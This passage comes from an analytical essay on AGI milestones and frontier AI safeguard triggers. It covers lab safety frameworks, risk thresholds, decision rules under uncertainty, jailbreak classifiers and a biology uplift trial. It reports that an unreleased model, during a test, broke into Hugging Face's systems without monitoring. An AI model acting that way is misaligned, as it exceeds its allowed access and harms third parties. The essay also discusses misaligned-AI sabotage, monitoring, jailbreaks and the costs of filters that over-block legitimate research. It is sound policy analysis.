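| Johnson | No definition is stable enough | Not shown to be AGI |

One way to tell the two kinds of disagreement apart is to ask whether the two sides expect different results from the same test. Walsh predicted that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Anyone with access to the model can look for such things, so this is a claim about facts. Forrester and Halperin, however, could agree about every test result and still give opposite verdicts. On the scale by Morris and colleagues, a system effective only in a specific domain would count as narrow AI, however well it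 performed there.

Forrester deserves credit for writing down its criteria 13 months before Astra's release, so it could not have fitted them to the result. It also accused critics of moving the definition of AGI toward superintelligence, and the list of tasks in the Marcus–Brundage bet partly supports this charge. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) describes the list as a way to make the "well-educated adult" standard concrete, but one of the tasks is to write an Oscar-caliber screenplay, which very few educated adults could do. Marcus and Brundage took some of the tasks from criteria for matching leading humans. An AI could therefore fail some of the tasks and still meet a more ordinary definition of AGI.

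The dispute over whether Astra is AGI is weak evidence either way, because people who use different definitions can go on disagreeing however capable a system is. In Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese commentator argued that the dispute itself shows that AGI has not arrived, because nobody would argue about a system that had really crossed the line. That might be true under a very strict definition, since critics would eventually run out of counterexamples if a system matched people at everything.

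### Evidence from paid work

Outsiders can at least partly check the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, since it refers to most economically valuable work. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 completed freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. An AI agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer did, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

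The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. In November 2026, the table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gave these results:

| Model | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |

With 240 projects, chance alone could move a score near 21% by about five points in either direction, so Astra and Opus 5.5 are effectively tied. Astra's gap to Fable 5.2 is far too large to be chance. Astra and Opus 5.5 both score far below 50%, and if the index were a fair sample of economically valuable work, no model in the table would meet the charter's definition.

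The projects are not quite a fair sample. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, projects that require talking to people, and work whose results take time to appear. The final set covers 23 of the 64 categories on Upwork, the platform where they found most of the projects. They also judged each project against the work of someone who does that kind of work for a living. Few people could match an architect, an animator and a data analyst, so a typical well-educated adult would probably score well below 21%. The result therefore counts against Astra under OpenAI's charter but is much weaker evidence about whether it meets the "well-educated adult" standard.

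The evaluators' agreement rate, above 94%, is also weak evidence that the standard is clear, because almost every project failed in 2025. Two judges who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. Agreement on newer models, which pass much more often, would be better evidence.

Other results show the same unevenness. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026) sets Astra's 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a very hard mathematics test, beside its 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests business workflows. Each score alone could give a reader a very different picture of the model.

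Halperin prefers to look at real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. He argues that if investors expected AI to greatly speed up economic growth, these rates should rise by roughly one percentage point for each extra point of growth. Roytburg reports that Astra's release barely changed them. Real interest rates are a useful measure because investors lose money when they are wrong, but they reflect expected economic effects, and a system could reach a given level on a capability scale years before companies reorganized around it.

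### What hindsight adds and where it misleads

Most outsiders could not test Astra on the day Brockman spoke, because OpenAI first released it to a limited group of customers. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that five figures in OpenAI's launch post changed after publication, including Astra's hallucination rate, which went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Waiting even a few weeks gives people time to catch such problems, use the model for ordinary work and run tests that the developer did not choose.

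A high score also seems less novel after a few months, which makes it easier to ask calmly what it is evidence of. Before Astra, the best ARC-AGI-3 scores that OpenAI published for comparison were 30% or lower. By mid-November, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all scored between about 97% and 100%. A result that seemed to mark a new era in September was by then normal for a leading model.

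Hindsight can mislead too. People used to newer systems may judge an old one by the same standards and decide that it was never impressive. They may also date the milestone to the launch they remember best. "Welcome to the AGI era" is a memorable line, and Brockman's prediction could come true partly because he made it. Later judges should therefore apply the criteria that existed at the time to the recorded results.

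Gradual change is harder to date because there may be no clear turning point. 吴 reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy expects AGI to blend into existing growth, with no turning point visible even afterward. Suppose a level on a scale requires success on 50% of some set of tasks, and a developer's models score 44% in March, 48% in June, 52% in September and 57% in December. If each score could be off by up to four points, the June model may already qualify, but the December model is the first that certainly does. The most accurate answer is therefore "between June and December", since choosing September would hide the uncertainty.

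### Living with a late or contested verdict

On a scale of progress toward AGI, a late verdict is acceptable because judges can backdate it and no safeguard has to wait for it. OpenAI did not need to settle whether Astra was AGI before it treated the model as Critical for cybersecurity. A disputed verdict is acceptable for the same reason, and it can be informative if readers can see what the judges disagreed about. Delays and disputes become a problem once someone attaches a payment or a legal duty to a level, as OpenAI and Microsoft once did in their contract.

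Whoever runs a scale can make its verdicts more trustworthy by publishing the criteria before testing, including the pass marks, the test harness and the number of attempts allowed. If the criteria turn out to be poor, the judges should give a verdict under them before adopting new ones. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the system improved or the standard became easier to meet.

The judges should come from several institutions, have no stake in the developer or its competitors, and have no public bet on the outcome. They should score the evidence separately before discussing it, so that one confident member does not sway the rest. The required majority should be fixed in advance. Five votes out of seven is reasonable, because one judge changing sides cannot then turn a four-to-three "no" into a "yes".

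The published verdict should give a range of dates and include any dissent, with each dissenter stating whether they object to the evidence or to the definition. A verdict on an imaginary system might read: "The system reached the Competent level, under version 1 of the criteria, between June and December 2027. Six of seven judges agree. The seventh accepts the test results but thinks the tasks include too little work with other people."

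## Defining a safeguard trigger and the actions it requires

A developer has to know in advance what finding will make it act and what it will do, whereas judges of a progress scale can take a year to reach a verdict. The developer uses its threat model to work backwards from a serious harm to the minimum capability that makes it possible. To make that capability a working trigger, the developer also has to choose something evaluators can observe and specify an action, a person responsible for it and a deadline.

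Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, calls its triggers Critical Capability Levels. It defines each one as the minimal set of capabilities a model must have to cause severe harm along one of the main foreseeable paths. The set has to be minimal because if the level were higher, some models below it could already cause the harm, and if it were lower, Google would have to restrict models that could not. The framework also has lower "tracked" levels for less severe harm.

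### From a harm to the least capability

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A capability gets its own triggers only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
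- **Severe:** the harm could reach the scale above.
- **Net new:** nobody could bring it about in the same way, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or cannot feasibly undo it.

The criteria exclude some serious risks. OpenAI dropped persuasion because it did not meet the criteria. It moved nuclear weapons to a list for further research, partly because nobody can fully study their development outside classified settings. Google does have a critical level for harmful manipulation but labels it exploratory.

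Finding the least capability requires identifying which step of the path stops people today. Suppose an attack has five stages, and an untrained person has a 90% chance of completing each of the first four but only a 2% chance of completing the fifth, so the chance of completing all five is about 1.3%. A model that made the first four stages certain would raise this only to 2%, while a model that raised the fifth stage from 2% to 20% would raise it to 13%. Yet the first model would score higher on a test that averages the five stages, at 80% against 76%. An average may be acceptable on a progress scale, but a safeguard trigger based on this one would direct attention to the less dangerous model.

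Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, applies this reasoning to new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. According to the policy, the main barrier to making them is scarce human expertise, so a model crosses the threshold if a well-funded team could use it instead of recruiting one of the few hundred or so specialists with the necessary expertise.

A designer must also specify the baseline against which to measure the model's help. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, Google uses a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, for new weapons, uses the best AI models of 2023. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) criticizes developers for choosing such different baselines. A baseline that changes with each new model is even worse. Suppose each model adds two percentage points to an attacker's chance of success, and the trigger is an increase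 of five points. The third model crosses the trigger if the baseline is fixed, but no model crosses it if evaluators compare each one only with the previous model.

### High and Critical

OpenAI's two levels correspond to two kinds of change in the risk. A model at High significantly increases an existing route to severe harm. A model at Critical presents a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. These are the thresholds in each area that OpenAI tracks:

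| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process of making a threat without people when connected to equipment |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of operationally relevant flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new attack strategies from a general goal |
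| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

In the biological row, the High and Critical thresholds differ in the user as well as the model's ability. High covers novices and known threats, while Critical covers experts and new threats. A model could in principle reach Critical before High, by giving experts original ideas that no novice could use. Triggers, unlike the levels of a progress scale, don't have to be reached in order, as long as each has its own test and response.

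### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Unlike these definitions, a *risk threshold* includes a limit on how likely the harm may be, as well as on its size, based on what an organization will accept. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung give examples from older industries. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For UK nuclear plants, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

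A simple model with invented numbers connects the two kinds of threshold. Suppose *N* groups a year seriously attempt an attack with access to a model, the model's full help raises each group's chance of success by *u*, and a share *s* of the groups get past the safeguards. For small risks, the added yearly chance of a successful attack is roughly

$$R = N \times u \times s$$

Suppose society tolerates an added risk of one in 1,000 per year and 20 groups make an attempt. Without safeguards, *s* is 1, so a model reaches that limit, and therefore the capability threshold, when it raises each group's chance of success by one in 20,000. A later model that raises the chance by one in 200 would add a risk of about 10% a year without safeguards, so its safeguards can let through at most 1% of the groups. The tolerated risk therefore determines both when the developer must act and how well the safeguards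 must work.

No company relies on this calculation, partly because its result depends heavily on how many groups there are. With two groups instead of 20, the capability threshold is ten times as high and the safeguards may let through 10%. Governments may have intelligence about that number, but companies mostly do not, and Koessler and colleagues warn that a company could exploit this uncertainty to produce the low estimate it wants. No practical trial could detect a one-in-20,000 change in success, either. Evaluators can, however, observe whether a model helps people with a difficult laboratory task, and that result is much less uncertain than an estimate of yearly deaths.

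Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. Stating a risk limit in advance makes it harder to decide later that whatever risk a model poses is acceptable. It can also make triggers equally strict across domains, but the limit has to cover the total risk across those domains. US rocket-launch rules once allowed a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers, and later replaced these with a single limit of about 100 in a million for all three. Similarly, a developer with separate triggers for biology, cybersecurity and AI research has to divide its total risk limit among them.

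Companies have mostly adopted only the last of these three steps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework 0% for expressing its risk tolerance in numbers because the framework states no probabilities for specific risks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* makes a related criticism, that capability thresholds mainly capture whether harm is possible and often neglect outside conditions such as who the attackers are. Both criticisms are fair. Publishing a rough range for the risk a company accepts, and the assumptions that connect that range to its thresholds, would help more than a made-up probability, which would not fix the problem.

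Regulators also base triggers on the computing power used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations pose systemic risk. Computing power is easy to measure, even before training starts, but it is a very rough guide to danger. Koessler and colleagues would use it only to pick out models that need a closer look.

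### Something to observe

Two evaluators could disagree about whether a model provides "meaningful help", even though the phrase describes the danger reasonably well. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends thresholds specific enough that evaluators with the same resources would reach the same answer. Companies get closer to this by adding test results to the verbal definition. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds", which are scores on automated tests that suggest a model may have reached High or Critical. A high score is not conclusive, so the company may follow it with expert testing or laboratory studies.

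Google sets "alert thresholds" to warn it if a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If a model reaches an alert threshold but Google judges the model to be still far from the critical level, Google may change the threshold. That makes sense when a test proves too easy, but a developer under pressure to release could use the same rule to dismiss a valid warning. Publishing the old threshold and the reason for the change would help outsiders judge whether the change was justified.

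Some triggers come too late. Google's critical level for accelerating AI research applies when a model "has been used" to speed up AI progress substantially, so the acceleration must already have begun. Its level for automating research instead applies when a model can do the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at comparable cost, so evaluators can look for that ability before anyone relies on it.

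Anthropic uses both kinds of evidence in its threshold for automated research, which applies if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it observes *or expects* a doubling in the speed of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if the inputs to AI normally grow ninefold in a year, they would have to grow 81-fold. Anthropic revised the wording twice in 2026 and acknowledged that the threshold had proved hard to define precisely.

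### Three ways to attach an action

The simplest way to attach an action to a trigger is to require a fixed list of controls. At its High threshold, OpenAI requires security practices such as multi-factor login, limits on model access, round-the-clock incident response and independent audits. An auditor can check each item, and employees know what to build. But a company can complete the list and still be unsafe if attackers find a way around the controls. Anthropic found such lists too rigid for future models because nobody could predict which controls would work.

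Another option is to specify an outcome. OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and Google's must reduce it to an "acceptable level". The developer can then replace a weak filter with a better one without rewriting its policy. However, neither phrase includes a number, and each company decides whether it has met its own standard.

The third way is to require a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer has to explain how its evidence supports the conclusion, so a reviewer can find any weak steps. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) considers such arguments for decisions about both development and deployment. Google requires a safety case before external deployment once a model reaches a critical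 level. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation should be a requirement for continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behavior. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration, because new abilities make AI models harder to analyze than aircraft or nuclear plants.

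A well-written argument can still be wrong, and its value depends on who reviews it. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good risk assessment, and would prefer third parties to judge whether the arguments are adequate.

The three approaches work best together. A short list of controls sets a minimum that outsiders can verify. A stated outcome prevents the developer from stopping at that minimum, and the developer must use a safety case to show that the controls achieve the outcome.

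Whichever approach a developer chooses, it should be ready before the trigger fires. OpenAI's 2025 framework listed no controls for the Critical level. It required OpenAI to halt further development until the company had specified them, and it anticipated an update before any model reached that level. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI announced a rewrite of the framework on August 18, 11 days after saying that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls but held back some larger training runs while it set new requirements for them. The lack of listed controls forced a pause, but OpenAI had to write the standard while waiting to resume work.

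### Anthropic's two columns

For each threshold, Anthropic now lists what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk of catastrophe low.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help for people with basic training in making known kinds of biological or chemical weapons | Maintain or improve its current "ASL-3" protections, including filters, controls on trusted users and security measures | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe |
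| Replacement of the scarce experts needed for new kinds of weapons | Apply protections at least as strong to more uses, and share policy recommendations with officials | The same argument for well-funded groups, probably with much stronger security |
| Misaligned AI (AI with harmful aims of its own) in high-stakes settings | Report on its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk | A strong argument that AI will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
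| Automated research in key fields | Run ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development work, and publish externally reviewed risk reports | A strong argument that state-backed users, company insiders and the models themselves are all unlikely to cause catastrophe |

Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to safeguards regardless of what others did. Anthropic now argues that if it paused alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace of AI development. It therefore does not commit unconditionally to the right-hand column, although it expects to meet the recommendations for known weapons and misaligned AI. It promises to delay its most advanced models if it has a clear lead, or if all its relevant competitors can show that they have contained catastrophic risk but it has not yet matched them.

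Readers can now see the gap between what Anthropic will do and what it thinks safety requires. Only the middle column is a safeguard trigger in the full sense. If Anthropic crossed the threshold for new weapons without the much stronger security in the right-hand column, it could report the shortfall, continue, and still comply with its policy.

Other developers also consider their competitors. Google may accept weaker protections if similar models with few safeguards are already public. OpenAI sets stricter conditions for relaxing its safeguards. It must rigorously confirm that a competitor has released such a model, find that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce it, and remain more protective than the competitor. These conditions address the danger, identified by Koessler and colleagues in 2024, that each company might act recklessly because it expects the others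 to.

### Why the stage matters

The same capability creates different dangers as a model moves from training to release.

| Stage | Main danger | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | The model takes harmful actions outside its test environment | Isolation, limited network and tool access, monitoring |
| Internal use | The model sabotages work, or an employee misuses it | Alignment tests (checks that it acts as intended), access controls, logs |
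| Release | Many users can try to misuse it | Refusals, filters, identity checks, account bans |
| Theft of weights | The thief removes the developer's safeguards | Security for the weights from the moment they exist |

A trigger that takes effect only at release does not protect against the first two dangers. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No outsider had misused it. According to Constantin, OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI now requires monitoring for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. The monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes and adds about 20% to computing costs.

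OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) has since called for different measures at each stage: containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that the company learned from the break-in that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

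Google requires safeguards at different stages depending partly on the type of risk. For misuse, including cyberattacks, it requires deployment safeguards such as filters only before external release, and relies on background checks and access limits for its own staff. For automated AI research, it also requires safeguards before high-risk internal use. Waiting until external release works well for a threat like a novice trying to make a biological weapon, who needs access to the model. It works less well for hacking, because a model can attack someone without a malicious user. Google would have to address a case like the Hugging Face break-in under its separate rules for misalignment. OpenAI's framework covers such a case more directly, because it requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model rated High for cybersecurity.

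How well a model's weights should be protected against theft depends on who would want them. Google recommends the same security level for models that reach its biological or cyber thresholds. That level is designed to resist insiders and well-resourced groups other than states. The people who would gain the most from a model's help with biology probably couldn't carry out a sophisticated theft. States might want a model that is good at hacking, but Google expects automated defenses to limit the damage. Google recommends much stronger security for a model that can automate AI research, because a thief with enough computing power could use it to build more capable models.

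### One biological threshold from start to finish

OpenAI's High threshold for biology addresses the threat of a novice without state backing who wants to use a known biological weapon. To see if a model could meaningfully help such a person, OpenAI tests whether it can supply sensitive information at five stages, from the initial idea to the release of an agent. Experts wrote the questions, some of which cover problems that arise in laboratory work. Other tests check whether the model can use relevant tools, such as ordering systems. If the scores pass the indicative thresholds, OpenAI can bring in experts to probe the model or commission laboratory studies.

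Once OpenAI decides that a model has reached High, it has to support at least one of three claims for every plausible way a user could cause the harm. The first is that users cannot get the dangerous help, because the model refuses and resists attempts to trick it. OpenAI can test this by having experts try to get that help. The second is that monitoring will catch users before they do unacceptable harm, which OpenAI can check by measuring how many planted attempts its monitors detect and how quickly staff respond. The third is that only trustworthy people have access, which depends on identity checks and on keeping banned users from opening new accounts.

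OpenAI must have the security controls in place while it develops the model, and the safeguards against misuse in place before external release. Because the deadline is tied to the release instead of a calendar date, late safeguards delay the release. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, makes the decision and can act without the group's recommendation, though the board can reverse it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide, but they need approval from the board and an independent trust if their case relies heavily on the risks that competitors already pose. Google's framework assigns the decision to "the appropriate governance function" without naming it.

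## Weighing false alarms against missed dangers

A company will seldom know for certain whether a model has reached a threshold. Evaluations usually give only a probability, and the company has to choose how high it must be before acting. The right choice depends on how bad a false alarm would be compared with a missed danger.

### The decision rule

Let *p* be the probability that a model has reached the dangerous level, and let *F* be the cost of a false alarm. Let *M* be the net cost of a miss, which is the harm the safeguards would have prevented minus what they would have cost. A developer that applies the safeguards makes a mistake only if the model is below the level, so its expected loss is (1 − *p*)*F*. A developer that does nothing has an expected loss of *pM*. Applying the safeguards is better when *pM* is larger than (1 − *p*)*F*, which is the same as

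$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

Suppose the safeguards cause a loss of 1 unit and would prevent 20 units of harm if the model were dangerous. Then *F* is 1 and *M* is 19, so the developer should act on any probability of danger above 5%. On a capability ladder, announcing a rung too early misleads people roughly as much as announcing it too late, so the same rule gives a threshold of about 50%.

The same 20% probability therefore fires the trigger but does not earn the rung:

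| Decision at *p* = 20% | Expected loss from saying yes | Expected loss from saying no | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply safeguards (*F* = 1, *M* = 19) | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.2 × 19 = 3.8 | Apply them |
| Award a rung (*F* = 1, *M* = 1) | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | Withhold it |

A developer doesn't need a precise figure for *M* to use the rule. If the chance of danger is 20%, it should act as long as a miss is more than four times as bad as a false alarm. Less effective safeguards raise the threshold for acting. If they would prevent only half of the 20 units of harm but be just as burdensome, *M* falls to 9 and the threshold rises to 10%.

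The rule also implies that most alarms will be false. If a developer acts on five separate occasions when the probability of danger is 20%, it should expect the model to have been dangerous only once, so a record of false alarms is not in itself a sign of bad judgment.

### Two burdens of proof

When a progress scale requires a 50% probability that a system has an ability, whoever wants to award the level must show that the system more likely than not has it. If safeguards apply at a 5% probability that a model is dangerous, the developer can leave them off only after ruling out the danger with at least 95% confidence.

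Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) applied the second standard. To keep a notably more capable model on its ordinary safeguards, the company had to map the main threats and run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. It also had to show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not elicit those skills, and forecast how much results might improve before the next round of tests. Otherwise, it would "act as though" the model had passed the threshold. Anthropic expected there might be a long period when a model was not demonstrably close to the threshold but the company still could not rule out the risk.

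If "cannot be ruled out" were taken literally, every safeguard would be triggered, because no test excludes every possibility. A developer therefore has to say how much evidence is enough. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 set two thresholds for a pair of long virology tasks. A score below 50% counted toward ruling the danger out, a score above 80% counted toward ruling it in, and a score in between called for more evaluation.

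Thin evidence can also make a model look safe. Anthropic concluded that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, could not replace the scarce experts needed for new kinds of weapons. MCNAIR reviewed the public case for this conclusion and found that it rested mostly on human-run evaluations. These may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. If one expert in ten would find a model useful, a panel of three would include no such expert 73% of the time.

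### Anthropic's precaution in May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with ASL-3 safeguards, the first time it had used them, without having decided that the model needed them. The threshold in question was significant help to people with a basic scientific education in making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The biological tests in the System Card pointed in different directions:

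| Test | Anthropic's line | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in people's written plans for acquiring a biological weapon | Acceptable up to 2.8 times; significant added risk from 5 times | 2.53 times |
| Two long virology tasks | Ruled out below 50%; ruled in above 80% | 83% and 72% |
| 33 questions on biological weapons | Better than experts on at least 27 | Better on 17 |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above it, but so was the previous model |
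| Four sets of biology research questions | Human level on all four | Human level on three |

In the planning trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan, which the consulting firm Deloitte graded. People with only the internet averaged 25%, and people who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards averaged 63%. The ratio, about 2.5, was just under the 2.8 line, but each average had a margin of 13 points either way. If the internet group's true average had been 20%, the ratio would have been about 3.2, above the line. However, every participant's plan contained critical failures. Deloitte's specialists, who questioned the model over three days, saw substantially more risk at some stages but also errors that would have stopped many attackers.

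The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 64% on the virology tasks, which also put it between the two lines. Anthropic still released it under the ordinary ASL-2 safeguards, because it improved people's plans only 1.7-fold and Deloitte found it clearly weaker than Opus 4. That was a reasonable reading of the evidence as a whole, but applying the virology lines strictly would have meant more tests before release.

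Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company acted early because it wanted the protections ready before it might need them and expected to have to improve them through use. It decided to do so after launching its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose results suggested that a successor would soon be near the threshold. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold.

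Anthropic kept the earlier safeguards, and the practice proved useful. The filters on Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, extend that work, and by then the case for them was much stronger. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company's assessments found the model could give a malicious user significant help not available elsewhere.

However, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms. Triggering safeguards early reduces the risk only where the safeguards run.

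### What the filters cost

The main safeguard against misuse was a set of *classifiers*, separate AI models that read requests and answers and block dangerous ones. They target *jailbreaks*, which are ways of wording a request to get around a model's safeguards, and especially universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests. Two costs are easy to measure: the extra computing power and the share of harmless requests that the classifiers wrongly block. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports both for its first system, described in 2025, and for the system that followed it in 2026:

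| | First system | Newer system |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing power | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Harmless requests wrongly refused | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Resistance to attack | Cut successful jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% | No universal jailbreak found in 1,700 hours of attempts |

The 0.38% is the increase over an unguarded model, and Anthropic did not find it statistically significant on real traffic. The 0.05% comes from a month of real traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that newer system, a check of the model's internal activity that uses very little compute screens every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. The first check can be oversensitive because its flags lead to a closer look instead of a refusal. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes the technical design.

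Research that reduces the burden of a safeguard, such as a filter, also justifies using it on weaker evidence of danger. If the safeguards in the earlier example imposed a burden of 0.1 units instead of 1 and still prevented 20 units of harm, the developer should apply them at any probability of danger above 0.5%.

These small drawbacks are those of a narrow filter, aimed at a small set of requests about biological weapons. By June 2026, Anthropic was no longer sure that a narrow filter was enough, because it was now concerned about well-resourced attackers and because models could do more real scientific work. When it launched Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology requests and had a weaker model answer them instead. All of Fable 5's filters together, including those for cybersecurity, triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions across all users, but they could trigger in nearly all of a biologist's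 sessions.

In August, Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that went to the weaker model by about 85%, but Fable 5 still could not be used for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic had knowingly accepted these restrictions because it would otherwise have had to hold the whole model back for weeks or months while it built a more precise filter.

### The case against firing cheaply

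In biology, *F* is plainly not close to zero, though someone who thinks only about catastrophe may treat it that way. Anthropic reports that its protein designers sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 but with some safeguards lifted for vetted users. Nine of 14 protein targets yielded strong candidates. If filters keep such a model from most researchers, some patients, whom nobody will be able to identify, may wait longer for treatments.

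Some of the blocked work is defensive. Scientists making a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, so a vaccine developer's request for help can look the same as an attacker's. Cybersecurity has a similar problem. In testing, Mythos took 31 minutes to write a working attack on a publicly disclosed flaw in Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Attackers with such a tool could strike soon after a flaw became public, so defenders would need comparable help quickly. Anthropic gives vetted defenders that help, but at the launch it had no clear timeline for widening access.

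Frequent alarms also wear out the people who respond to them. Suppose ten of every ten million requests are dangerous, and a filter catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 0.05% of the rest. Reviewers would see about 5,000 harmless requests and nine or ten dangerous ones. After a few hundred harmless flags in a row, a reviewer may well stop reading closely.

Alarms can also damage a company's credibility. Fable 5 also came with limits on its help with AI research, and Fortune (2026) reports that these drew sharp criticism, including from AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, complained that he had lost access "in an under the table fashion". Anthropic could have avoided part of this damage by announcing the limits clearly.

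A last objection is that if crossing a threshold automatically leads to very expensive measures, the developer has a reason not to declare that it has crossed one. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, report that Anthropic gave this as one justification for rewriting its policy in February 2026. An expensive response can make a trigger less sensitive in practice, even if its written definition is strict.

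All of these costs belong in *F*, and counting them raises the bar but may not change the decision. If they raised the cost of the safeguards from 1 to 3 units, and the safeguards still prevented 20 units of harm, the bar would rise from 5% to 15%. A developer who puts the probability at 20% should still apply the safeguards.

### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic had also hoped to use its thresholds to persuade others to act. When a model crossed one, the company would add safeguards, show its evidence to governments and competitors, and ask them to do the same. In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that this plan had mostly not worked. In biology, inconclusive tests had left its models in what it called a "zone of ambiguity".

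Anthropic did not name the long laboratory trial that had failed to settle the matter, but it was probably the one Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They thank Anthropic staff for help with the study, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which Anthropic works with other developers, partly funded it.

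Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models, without safety classifiers, as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, all participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so.

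Despite this result, AI may still have helped. In the cell-growing task, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it, although chance could explain that gap. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

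The central tasks proved too hard for the trial to produce a clear result. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

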